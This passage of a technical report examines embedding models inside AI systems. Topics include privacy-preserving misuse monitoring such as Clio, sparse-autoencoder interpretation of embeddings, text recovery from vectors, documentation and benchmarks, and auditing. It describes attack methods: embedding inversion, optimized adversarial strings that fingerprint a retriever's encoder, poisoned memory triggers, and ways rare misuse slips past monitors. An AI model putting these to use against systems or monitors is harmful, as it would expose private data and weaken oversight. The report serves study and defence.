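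Their evidence that Urania leaks less than the simplified Clio is weak. A detector that tried to tell whether a sensitive conversation was in the data had an AUROC of 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio, a difference small enough to be chance with only 200 runs. *CLIOPATRA* provides better evidence. With Claude models and a fairly weak privacy guarantee (ε of 25), Urania cut the attack's precision from 100% to 48%.

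Differential privacy also conflicts with the search for rare misuse. It limits how much any single conversation can affect the output, so the output can hardly reveal a single dangerous one. A company could publish results from a differentially private system, but its safety team would still need another way to find such conversations.

### Clio and its alternatives in 2026

Anthropic has begun to let outside researchers design studies for the system. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), the AI evaluator METR and groups at Stanford and Oxford each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May, receiving only aggregated results. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) is an academic study of this kind, covering 249,834 Claude.ai conversations. When such studies reveal violations of Anthropic's rules, the company passes the aggregated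 data to its safeguards team. Anthropic says the system still embeds summaries and clusters them with k-means, but its 2026 appendix doesn't name the current encoder.

Anthropic also used the system before the 2026 US midterm elections. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week, about 0.002% of which broke the company's election rules. That is about five conversations if the percentage refers to the whole sample. Five conversations would be unlikely to form their own cluster, so the figure probably comes from questions that Claude answered about each conversation.

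Other developers' published systems rely less on embeddings, according to Annamalai and colleagues. OpenAI uses language-model classifiers with fixed labels, up to 333 per classifier. Microsoft clusters with a language model in its study of health conversations, and Google's system assigns conversations to categories. Fixed labels avoid the problems of k-means, but they can't reveal a kind of use that is missing from the list. These descriptions come from studies of how people use chatbots, so they don't show how the three companies look for misuse.

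*CALLIOPE* (October 2026) proposes a private system that uses no embeddings. In one of its tests, a language model sees several summaries from one cluster and one from another, and must pick the one that doesn't belong. Anthropic could run the same test on Clio's clusters to compare encoders, but it would still need to plant examples of rare misuse to measure how often they end up hidden in a large cluster.

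## What can be read from an embedding

Planting known examples can show that an encoder puts two conversations close together, but not which properties of the texts caused this. The numbers in a vector don't reveal those properties by themselves, because each number usually contributes to many concepts and each concept is spread over many numbers.

### Splitting a vector into named features

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few items from a long list of features. Interpretability researchers had used the method mostly on activations inside language models when O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied it to text embeddings. The network has its own encoder, which is separate from the embedding model, and a decoder:

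h = σ(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d h + b_d

Here x is the embedding, h lists how strongly each feature is active, and x̂ is the reconstructed embedding. Training sets the weights W and constants b. σ is a simple function, often one that sets negative values to zero. Each column of W_d is one feature's direction in embedding space.

Because h is longer than x, the network could reconstruct the vector perfectly without finding anything meaningful. Training therefore also discourages it from using many features at once. A common loss is

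L = (1/d)‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |hᵢ|

where d is the length of the embedding. The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight. This penalty tends to weaken even the features that should be active, so O'Neill and colleagues used a top-k rule instead, which keeps the k largest values in h and sets the rest to zero.

The autoencoders were trained on about 425,000 astronomy and computer science abstracts, embedded with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. An autoencoder with 3,072 features, 16 of them active at a time, missed about 23% of the variation between embeddings in its reconstruction. A larger one, with 128 of 12,288 features active, missed about 9%.

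Features come without labels, so GPT-4o labeled each one by describing what distinguished the five abstracts that activated it most from some that did not activate it. GPT-4o mini then used the label to predict whether the feature would be active for six abstracts, three of which activated it. The median correlation between its confidence and the true answer was 0.85 to 0.98 in astronomy and 0.65 to 0.71 in computer science. This test may be too easy, because the team picked the non-activating abstracts at random. Most were probably on unrelated topics, so a label that was much too broad could still pass. Labels also became less accurate as the autoencoders used more features, so the autoencoders with the most faithful reconstructions had the features that were hardest to describe.

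### What the features explain about a score

If the feature directions have length 1 and are nearly at right angles to one another, the dot product of two reconstructed embeddings a and b is roughly

a · b ≈ Σᵢ hᵢgᵢ

where h and g are the feature strengths of the two texts. (This leaves out the constant b_d.) Suppose two sentences about a bridge both have a strength of 0.8 for "bridges" and 0.5 for "opening dates". These features add 0.64 and 0.25 to the score, so a developer can see that 0.89 of it comes from the shared topic.

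A successor study, *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (Shin and Kim, 2026), found features that help to explain why contradictory texts score as similar. It analysed E5-large-v2, an open embedding model, using 3.8 million Wikipedia sentences. With 32 of 12,288 features active, its autoencoder explained 92.6% of the variation. The sentences that most activate one feature, labelled "Critical Reception of Media", include one about overwhelmingly negative reviews and one about a positive reception. The feature reflects the topic, so it would raise the similarity of two reviews that disagree. Another feature responds to the name Ajax, whether it refers to a football club, a ship or a Greek hero. But some features are precise, including one for the number 21, so an embedding can give a particular number its own direction.

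Changing a feature tests whether it affects search results. Shin and Kim took a query about updated safety guidelines for machinery operators and set its "Industrial Safety" feature to zero. The top result fell to ninth place, and sentences about changes in regulations moved up. They report selected examples. O'Neill and colleagues ran a larger test with 50 queries in each field, raising one feature and lowering another. A language model then tried to identify the changed features from the search results. When the changes moved the query's embedding equally far, the model was about 20% more accurate after feature edits than after another model had rewritten the query in words.

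These explanations are least reliable for the borderline cases that matter most to a similarity gate. If the embeddings of a sentence and its negation have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.96, the squared distance between them is only 2 − 2 × 0.96 = 0.08. If embeddings are centered on zero, an explanation that leaves 7.4% of the variation unexplained has an average squared error of about 0.07 per vector. The unexplained part could therefore contain nearly all of the difference between the two sentences.

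Small overlaps between features can also add up. In Shin and Kim's autoencoder, the average cosine similarity between two feature directions is 0.04, which corresponds to nearly a right angle. But two texts that share 32 features have 992 pairings of different features, all of which can contribute to the similarity score, so a list of shared features may leave out a large part of the explanation for that score.

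### Features from a language model

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built an embedding with named positions from the start. They ran each text through Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and applied an existing sparse autoencoder to the activations at one layer. For each of the autoencoder's 65,536 features, they kept the highest value across the text's tokens.

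The resulting vectors can represent how a text is written as well as what it is about. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", an ordinary embedding model returned a text about repetitive loops, while the researchers' method returned a text that kept repeating itself. Ordinary embeddings grouped solutions to school mathematics problems by subject, such as money or time. When the researchers kept only the features related to reasoning, the groups reflected the style of the solution instead. A safety team could use this method to group conversations by the model's behaviour.

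The method was tested on datasets with known differences. A language model rated how well the top five features matched the true difference, giving 1 for the same idea and 0.5 for a related one. The average score was 0.75 for film genres and 0.80 for tone of voice.

This method could replace an embedding model, but it doesn't explain existing ones. Its features come from Llama, so they can't show why all-mpnet-base-v2 put two of Clio's summaries in the same cluster. It also takes more compute to run than an ordinary embedding model, and Jiang and colleagues note that it isn't designed to measure overall similarity.

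### The direction of "not" in CLIP

Tests of similarity scores show that many encoders handle negation badly. This may be because the vector contains no information about the word "not", or because the similarity calculation fails to use it. *Similarity Is Not Logic* separates these causes in CLIP by taking many kinds of object and subtracting the text vector for "X" from the vector for "not X". The differences pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.62, so "not" moves the vector in a fairly consistent way. Used alone, this direction ranked an image without the object above an image with it about 70% of the time.

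The full similarity score does the opposite. For queries of the form "no X", CLIP ranked the image without the object higher only 11.2% of the time. To explain this, the researchers split the text vector t into a part that lies along the vector for the object and a remainder at right angles to it. An image with vector v then gets the score

v · t = v · t_object + v · t_remainder

In an example with invented numbers, the query is "no dog". The object part of the query adds 0.27 to the score of a photograph of a dog and 0.18 to the score of a photograph of an empty street. The remainder, which reflects the negation, adds −0.02 and 0.01, so the dog photograph still scores higher, at 0.25 to 0.19. Multiplying the remainder by four changes the scores to 0.19 and 0.22, and the street photograph then scores higher. In the researchers' tests, strengthening the remainder raised accuracy on single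 negations from 12% to about 66%.

Because the vector contains information about negation, developers can keep the encoder and the stored vectors and change only the calculation. Without that information, they would have to retrain or replace the encoder and then embed their whole collection again. Retraining also did not help much. Five versions of CLIP that other researchers had fine-tuned to better handle negation or word order scored between 9.3% and 19.0% on the same test, where guessing scores 50%.

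The most successful repair for "no X" queries was to have CLIP estimate the probability that X is present and subtract it from 1, which was right 88.7% of the time. This reverses the ranking for "X", so it works about as well as CLIP recognises the object. The program first has to identify what the query negates, which is easy for "no dog" but harder in ordinary prose.

For queries such as "neither a dog nor a cat", the remainder points the wrong way. Used alone, it ranked images correctly only 17% of the time, so strengthening it would make the results worse. A program can still score the two objects separately and combine the results. Because a repair that works for "no" can fail for "neither", developers need to diagnose each kind of phrase separately.

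The study covers queries with one or two visible objects, so it doesn't establish the same cause for text-only encoders. The audit of similarity gates does suggest it is the same for the strongest text-only encoders.

### Recovering text from vectors

A more direct way to find out what a vector contains is to try to reconstruct the text from it. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called vec2text, in which a trained model generates a candidate text, embeds it, and revises it to bring its vector closer to the original. With vectors from GTR, an open encoder from Google, the method recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly. It also recovered 89% of full names from embeddings of short extracts of clinical notes, in which other researchers had replaced the patients' names with invented ones. A later replication, *Rethinking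 the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), obtained similar scores after one round of revision. For GTR vectors, its reconstructions scored 49.4 on BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, compared with 50.7 in the original paper.

Vec2text needs millions of texts paired with their vectors, and repeated queries to the encoder. Later methods need less. *ALGEN* (Chen, Xu and Bjerva, 2025) used at most 1,000 pairs to translate one encoder's vectors into the space of another, which already had a trained text generator. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) learned a translation with no pairs and no access to the original encoder, but needed a large collection of that encoder's vectors. *Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no training or leaked pairs but does query the encoder.

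| Study | Access needed besides the vectors | What was recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Encoder queries, millions of pairs | 92% of 32-token texts, exactly (GTR) |
| Chen and colleagues | 1,000 pairs | Partial text, with a ROUGE-L of about 41 (two OpenAI encoders) |
| Jha and colleagues | No pairs or queries, but many vectors | Some information from up to 80% of 50 emails |

The results with little access are weaker than they may sound. With a single pair, ALGEN's ROUGE-L was about 10, compared with 7 for random vectors. The 80% figure comes from the best combination of encoders, and a language model judged whether each reconstruction revealed anything about the email. When Jha and colleagues translated between encoders built on different base models, the translated vector was closest to the correct one for 82% to 100% of ordinary passages, but for only 1% to 60% of medical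 records.

Embeddings from newer commercial encoders also reveal text. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (November 2026), Elaasar and Lopes trained vec2text for three encoders and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters. It recovered 24.5% of general instructions and 47.4% of health-related ones from text-embedding-3-small, ignoring capitalization. The rates were 18.5% and 31.6% for Mistral's encoder, and 11.1% and 14.8% for GTR. The health-related texts were prompts, not patient records, and their repetitive phrasing may have made them easier to recover.

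GTR's low recovery rates here are compatible with the 92% reported in 2023, because Elaasar and Lopes used different texts and a much less thorough search. In the 2023 study, considering several candidate texts at each revision raised exact recovery from 40.6% to 92.0% for the same vectors. A failed recovery is therefore weak evidence that the embedding lacks the information.

A successful recovery is much stronger evidence. An exact copy must include every number and every "not", so the vector for a short text often contains details that a similarity score hardly reflects. With an older OpenAI encoder, however, exact recovery fell from 60.9% for texts of about 32 tokens to 8.0% for texts averaging 81 tokens. The vector for a whole web page may well have lost the details that a classifier head needs.

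Vectors of short texts need much the same privacy protection as the texts themselves. This affects the proposal to share stored embeddings for research on reward models if the original conversations are private. It matters less for many retrieval systems, which keep the text next to the vector, so a thief who copied the whole store would already have the text.

Keeping the encoder's name secret offers limited protection. Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026) showed in *Embedding Inference Attack* that when a search system's document collection is public, the documents it returns are enough to identify which of several known encoders it uses. Adding noise to the vectors may help more. Morris and colleagues found that a small amount reduced the BLEU score of the reconstructed text to 13% of its original value, while search quality fell by only 2%. But Chen and colleagues tested several defences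 against ALGEN, and none worked.

### How much of this work exists

Few embedding models have had this kind of analysis. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues counted at least 150 text embedding models released in recent years. O'Neill and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to one model, Shin and Kim applied them to another, and *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) applied them to a third, the retriever SimLM. Other studies exist, but even ten times as many analyzed models would leave most of the 150 unexamined. None of the three is Arctic Embed M, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 or all-mpnet-base-v2, the encoders used in many of the filters, memory systems and monitors described above.

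The available tools for language models are also larger. The Llama autoencoder that Jiang and colleagues used has over five times as many features as Shin and Kim's, and 61,521 of its features have labels. But it covers only one layer of one model. Goodfire, the company that trained it, also removed many of the features related to harm, and that gap matters for safety work.

The work on encoders is also shallower, because these autoencoders analyse only the finished vector and can't show at which layer the encoder lost a detail or merged two meanings. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* says that earlier studies of this kind mostly interpreted the vectors and paid little attention to why a search returns particular results.

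Small open encoders are in some ways easier to study than language models. Most of the encoders Jha and colleagues used have between 109 and 278 million parameters, and all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is smaller. Researchers can download them, inspect every layer and embed millions of texts with little compute. Researchers also have only one output vector per text to explain, whereas a language model generates its answer token by token. Pooling makes it harder to trace a feature back to the words that produced it, because the final vector doesn't identify them. With a closed encoder such as text-embedding-3-small, outside researchers can analyse only the vectors.

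## How embedding models are tested and documented compared with frontier language models

Most developers rely on documentation and benchmark scores when choosing an embedding model, and few analyse its vectors first. The main document for a frontier language model is a system card, a long report that usually covers tests for dangerous capabilities, jailbreaks and unwanted behaviour, and sometimes includes results from outside evaluators. The documents for embedding models are much shorter and cover fewer kinds of test.

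### What developers publish

Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, survey how people test large language models. Developers test them before release, and outside researchers test the public versions. The tests cover factual accuracy, bias, privacy, reasoning and resistance to attack. Access to training data remains limited.

Google DeepMind's *EmbeddingGemma model card* describes the encoder that the CuraWeb team chose for deduplication. Google DeepMind trained it on about 320 billion tokens of web pages, code and synthetic text. The company removed child sexual abuse material and some personal information, and also filtered for "content quality", but doesn't explain how it judged this. The card's only test results are scores on the MTEB benchmark.

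The card warns in general terms about sarcasm, figurative language, and gaps in the training data that can limit "the model's responses". An embedding model doesn't write responses, so this passage was probably adapted from a language model's card. The card lists duplicate detection as an intended use but gives no error rate for it. Li and colleagues found that more than a third of this model's closest matches were not duplicates. The advice on fact-checking is more useful, because it says the model should find evidence "supporting or refuting" a statement. A careful developer could infer that a high similarity score doesn't mean two texts agree.

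OpenAI publishes less about text-embedding-3. Its 2024 announcement, *New embedding models and API updates*, gives prices and average scores on MTEB and on MIRACL, a test of multilingual search. It also mentions that embeddings power knowledge retrieval in ChatGPT, OpenAI's main product. The current guide, *Vector embeddings*, repeats the MTEB scores and adds that the models have no information about events after September 2021. Neither document describes the training data or reports any test for bias or resistance to attack.

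An older version of the guide, from when text-embedding-ada-002 was the recommended model, gave developers more information. In it, OpenAI reported evidence of bias from two sets of tests, SEAT and Winogender. Its models associated European American names with positive sentiment more strongly than they did African American names, and associated negative stereotypes with Black women. OpenAI called the tests preliminary and advised developers to run their own. These results may describe OpenAI's previous models rather than ada-002, because the same passage gives August 2020 as the limit of the models' knowledge, while a table in the guide gives September 2021 for ada-002.

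Cohere's *Representation Benchmarks*, in a copy from 2024, also gives SEAT results for an embedding model, several of which showed no significant bias. Cohere warns that performance varies with language, dialect and subject. OpenAI's 2021 card for CLIP advised against any deployment. Outside researchers have also studied bias in embedding models, for example in *Bias in Text Embedding Models* (2024). It is therefore too strong to call bias in these models "unexamined", although OpenAI's current guide contains less about it than the old one. OpenAI may still run bias tests without publishing the results.

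The table compares the two embedding models' documents with Neumann and Singh's account of language model testing. Their account describes a whole field, so the last column shows common practice, which individual developers may not follow.

| | EmbeddingGemma | text-embedding-3 | Large language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | General description | Not described | Limited access for auditors |
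| Bias tests | General warning, no results | None reported | Common |
| Adversarial tests | None reported | None reported | Common |
| Outside evaluation | None reported | None reported | Common for public models |
| Stated limits | Nuance, sarcasm, gaps in training data | No knowledge after September 2021 | Vary by model |
| Notice of retirement | None stated, but users can keep a copy | At least six months | At least six months for most OpenAI models |

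OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires any generally available model, whether an embedding model or a language model, unless safety or legal concerns require faster action. In November 2026, its list of coming retirements included GPT-5, GPT-4o and o3 but no embedding model. OpenAI's text-embedding-3, released in January 2024, will therefore outlast several newer language models.

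### What MTEB measures

The scores in these documents come mostly from MTEB, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark. The paper that introduced it, *MTEB* (2022), describes eight types of task in 112 languages. In nearly 5,000 experiments on more than 30 models, no model was best at everything. The current English version has 41 datasets and seven types of task, according to *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026). These include search, classification, clustering and judging how similar two sentences are, which closely match how AI pipelines use embeddings.

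MTEB reports two averages. One counts every dataset equally, and the other averages the scores within each type of task, then averages those results. Suppose a model scores 80 on three search datasets and 30 on one summarisation dataset. The first average is (80 + 80 + 80 + 30)/4, or 67.5, and the second is (80 + 30)/2, or 55. EmbeddingGemma's English averages are 69.67 and 65.11, so the types of task it does worse on probably have fewer datasets.

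Either average can hide the failures described in earlier sections. A similarity gate needs one threshold that works for every pair of texts, but MTEB's measures for search and sentence similarity depend only on how the scores rank items. A model can do well on them even if no fixed threshold would separate right matches from wrong ones. MTEB supplies the labels for its classification tasks, so a high score isn't evidence about the labels a developer uses for a quality filter. The clustering score measures how well a model groups a whole dataset, so the way it groups five unusual conversations among a thousand would barely affect the score. Ordinary test sets also don't contain entries that an attacker wrote to rank highly.

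Choosing an encoder by its MTEB scores could lead a developer to one that handles negation badly. When Truong and colleagues trained all-mpnet-base-v2 on negated sentences, it did much better on NevIR, but its MTEB scores for search and clustering fell. A developer comparing the two versions on those scores would keep the original, which would suit many search engines but not a similarity gate.

The scores can also overstate a model's general ability. *Recent advances in text embedding* (2024), a review of leading models, notes that it is unclear whether MTEB's test data resembles the data the models trained on. A model's average score also depends on which datasets the benchmark includes. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings* (2026) points out that averaging treats different measures as comparable and can favour models that do well on overrepresented tasks or languages.

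Researchers have proposed tests that are harder to prepare for. *PTEB* (2025) paraphrases the test texts each time it runs. The paper also describes RTEB, a benchmark that keeps some of its test sets private. Frank and Afli (2026), in *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)*, use a language model to change the style, length or language of test texts. They evaluated 16 open models on 32 datasets and used 4,800 human ratings to check the changes on a sample of English texts. Models that performed well under one kind of change did not always perform well under another, so a single robustness score would hide useful differences.

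A style test of this kind might have warned FineWeb-Edu's developers early about the problem found in the Wikipedia-style audit, but it could not have replaced the audit, because the effect also depends on the labels and the threshold. New models still compete mainly on benchmark averages. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Google's latest encoder as better than models two to twelve times its size. Zhang and colleagues list safety and bias among the directions for future research beyond the field's traditional goals.

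### EU rules and security guidance

Part of the difference in documentation comes from the law. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to document them. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Embedding models do none of these things, so they normally fall outside the definition.

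Small embedding models are also far below the computing threshold. A common rule of thumb allows six operations for each parameter and each training token. Google's *EmbeddingGemma* page gives the first version's size as 308 million parameters, so its training took roughly

6 × 308 million × 320 billion ≈ 5.9 × 10²⁰ operations

This is about 1/170 of the threshold, though it excludes the earlier training of the Gemma 3 model that EmbeddingGemma started from. The Commission calls its criteria indicative, so an unusual model could be treated differently. These rules probably don't apply to an ordinary text encoder released on its own.

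The Act may still cover an embedding model indirectly, when a developer uses one to prepare a language model's training data. Developers of general-purpose models must keep records of how they cleaned and filtered their data, and publish a summary of its content. Google (2026) published such a summary for its Gemma 4 language models in July. A developer could probably describe its filtering in general terms without naming the encoder or the threshold, but an auditor would need to know both to repeat the filtering.

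Security guidance deals with embeddings more directly. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, gives "Vector and Embedding Weaknesses" its own entry in its 2025 list for language-model applications. Sharma explains that the entry covers recovering text from stored vectors and planting malicious content for a retriever to find. OWASP advises developers to control who can read each part of a vector store, check the source of documents before adding them, and log what the system retrieves.

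This advice suits the memory attacks described earlier, since a log can show which planted note reached the agent and source checks may keep some notes out. It gives little protection against errors without an attacker. A store with perfect access control can still return the wrong article about the bridge, and a similarity gate can let through a reversed instruction from a trusted colleague.

### Auditing how components affect one another

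Neumann and Singh argue that audits usually look either at a language model or at a finished application. Auditors who test a component, such as a safety filter, usually hold the rest of the system constant. An audit of the finished application may reveal a bad result without showing which component caused it. Neumann and Singh call the combined effect of components that pass data to one another a "cascade" and want auditors to study it directly. The components they list include retrieval systems and safety filters, both of which can contain embedding models.

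Neumann and Singh's main example is a hypothetical workplace chatbot for mental health. An employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies all of this as a crisis. A language model then writes a response based on a crisis plan, and the employer files a formal report. Each component may have worked as its developer intended, but together they turned a passing complaint into a formal case. Neumann and Singh don't measure how often such things happen.

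They give three reasons why these effects are hard to trace. Components can change one another's behaviour, so testing them one by one may miss a problem. Different companies control different parts, and each can usually observe only its own. Requests can also take different paths through the system, especially when an agent chooses its own tools.

Nemotron-CC illustrates the first difficulty. It exempted pages from older hand-written filters if an embedding-based classifier scored them highly. An auditor who tested only those filters would find that they remove many bad pages, and might never learn that high-scoring pages skip them. Testing a classifier alone can also exaggerate a problem. For example, DCLM's full pipeline removed nearly all of the Poison Fountain text that its classifier had rated highly.

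Neumann and Singh propose finding such effects by tracing data through each point where components meet, testing a system in several configurations, and checking whether safety components still work when other components change. They also suggest involving the people who run or use different parts of the system. For an agent with memory, such a trace might record the stored notes, their similarity scores, which notes the retriever returned, and the action that followed. An auditor could then replace the encoder and rerun the same requests.

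The proposal covers training less completely. Neumann and Singh focus on the period between a language model's release and its use, though they also cite work on tracing data during development. By the time of release, quality filters, deduplication and embedding rewards have already shaped the model. An auditor would need records from the training pipeline, including samples of the pages it removed, because the finished model contains no list of them.

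Tracing has risks too. A full record of prompts and retrieved notes could contain private information, and Neumann and Singh warn that publishing details of safety components may help attackers. An auditor with confidential access could avoid some of these risks, but would first have to know which components exist.

### Identifying a retriever from the outside

Outsiders can sometimes identify the embedding model a company uses without the company's help. *The TellTail of Embeddings* (Garra, Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) presents a method that works even when a system shows only a language model's answers. An earlier attack by Raelijohn and colleagues required access to the documents returned by the search.

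A simple method can identify a retrieval system's encoder when the passages it returns are visible. Garra and colleagues sent 20 ordinary queries about one topic, Harry Potter, and collected the returned passages. They then ran the same queries over those passages with each candidate encoder and looked for identical results. If the system showed the passages in ranked order, two passages per query were enough to classify every system correctly. Without the order, they needed about five passages per query to reach 95% accuracy.

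When only the answer is visible, they attach a string of 30 tokens to a harmless query. A program searches for the string s that solves

maximise sim( R(q + s), z )

where R is one candidate encoder, q is the query, and z is the average embedding of ten passages about Harry Potter. The query itself might be about George Washington. If the answer shows that the system retrieved passages about Harry Potter, the string worked, which suggests that the system uses encoder R.

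The string has to work on one encoder and fail on others. At first, many strings worked on several encoders because they contained words related to the target topic, so Garra and colleagues banned those words. With those words banned, an average of 90.4 of the top 100 passages were about Harry Potter on the intended encoder, compared with 3.8 on other encoders.

They tested 53 retrievers and prepared strings for 19 of them. The correct answer for the other 34 was "unknown". With ten queries per candidate, or 190 in all, the method was right for 49 of the 53 retrievers (the reported 92.5%). A program that always answered "unknown" would have been right 64% of the time, so the 92.5% figure makes the task look somewhat harder than it was.

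The method was less accurate on OpenWebUI, a popular application for chatting with documents. It was right for 44 of the 53 retrievers (83%), missing three of the 19 known encoders and wrongly accepting six of the 34 unknown ones. OpenWebUI rewrites queries before searching, which can damage the special strings, so the researchers first told the language model to leave the next message unchanged. They also added a reranker, which had little effect.

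An auditor could use this method to check whether a provider runs the encoder it advertises. This should take fewer queries than a full search, because the auditor needs strings for only one model. But the method falsely matched six of 34 unknown encoders, so the auditor would need further evidence before making a firm accusation. It also mistook the first version of Nomic's encoder for version 1.5, so it might catch a switch to a different model family but miss a version change, which could still break a classifier head.

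The auditor also needs to know something about what the documents contain and to see an answer that depends on the search. These requirements rule out several of the uses described in earlier sections. Nobody can query a quality filter that finished running before training began, and users receive no answers from Clio's clusters. Garra and colleagues did not test systems that combine embeddings with keyword search.

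An attacker can use the same method to choose an attack suited to a particular encoder. Garra and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on keeping the model's name secret. They had early trouble with strings that worked on several encoders, which suggests that secrecy was weak protection anyway, since an attacker may not need to identify the encoder. The trigger phrases in *AgentPoison* often worked across models too. Publishing the encoder's name would help auditors and probably give attackers only a modest advantage.

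### Is more testing worth the cost?

An embedding model can't write malware or persuade anyone, so most of the tests in a frontier system card don't apply to it. Its errors matter only when another component acts on them, and developers have good reason to spend most of their testing budget on the system users interact with. Many embedding models are also free to download, so anyone worried about one can test it.

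Some evidence supports testing the whole system first. In the study of sleeper memory attacks, the choice of retriever mattered little for related tasks, while the assistants' decisions about what to save mattered a great deal. Auditing the encoder would have revealed little about the main weakness. In AgentAuditor, wrong labels on a quarter of the reference cases did more damage than the worst choice of encoder.

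Encoders are also fairly easy to replace when a system still has the original text. At OpenAI's listed rate of about 62,500 pages per dollar, re-embedding 100 million pages with text-embedding-3-small would cost about $1,600. Even so, OpenAI alarmed some customers in April 2026 when it included this model in a list of planned retirements, before a correction removed it (*Deprecation notice*, OpenAI developer forum). In *Open Sourcing text-embedding-3-small after deprecation*, a developer objected that switching would mean re-embedding an entire history.

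For many companies, computing the new vectors would be the easy part of replacing an encoder. The old thresholds may not suit the new scores, and any classifier head would need to be retrained and retested. A company also can't tell whether the replacement is better or worse without labelled examples from its own traffic, so replacing an encoder is practical only if someone has kept a way to test what it does.

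An encoder that has already filtered training data is much harder to replace. FineWeb-Edu's developers could run a different filter over the same pages using a few thousand chip-hours, but this would not change any language model already trained on the old selection. Correcting one of those models would require retraining it from scratch or training it further on the missing material, and the further training might not be enough.

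Testing the finished model is also a poor way to find such a fault. Suppose a model performs badly on questions asked in a minority dialect. The cause might be the quality filter, deduplication, later training or a shortage of such text on the web. To tell these causes apart, a developer would have to train several models that differ in only one step. Sampling pages before and after each filter takes far fewer resources and can show whether that filter removed the dialect pages. The audit of CLIP filtering found differences in pass rates this way, without training a model.

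Product tests can also miss failures in monitors. A chatbot may answer every test question safely while its misuse detector fails to flag a coordinated group of accounts. The chatbot's answers would not show this failure, so the safety team has to test the detector separately, for example with planted cases.

The makers of a popular encoder could test it once on negation, changed numbers, writing style and major languages, and publish the results for thousands of developers to use. Those developers would still have to test their own labels and thresholds, but such tests can be small. Frias needed only 71 rewrites to show that the drift guard failed.
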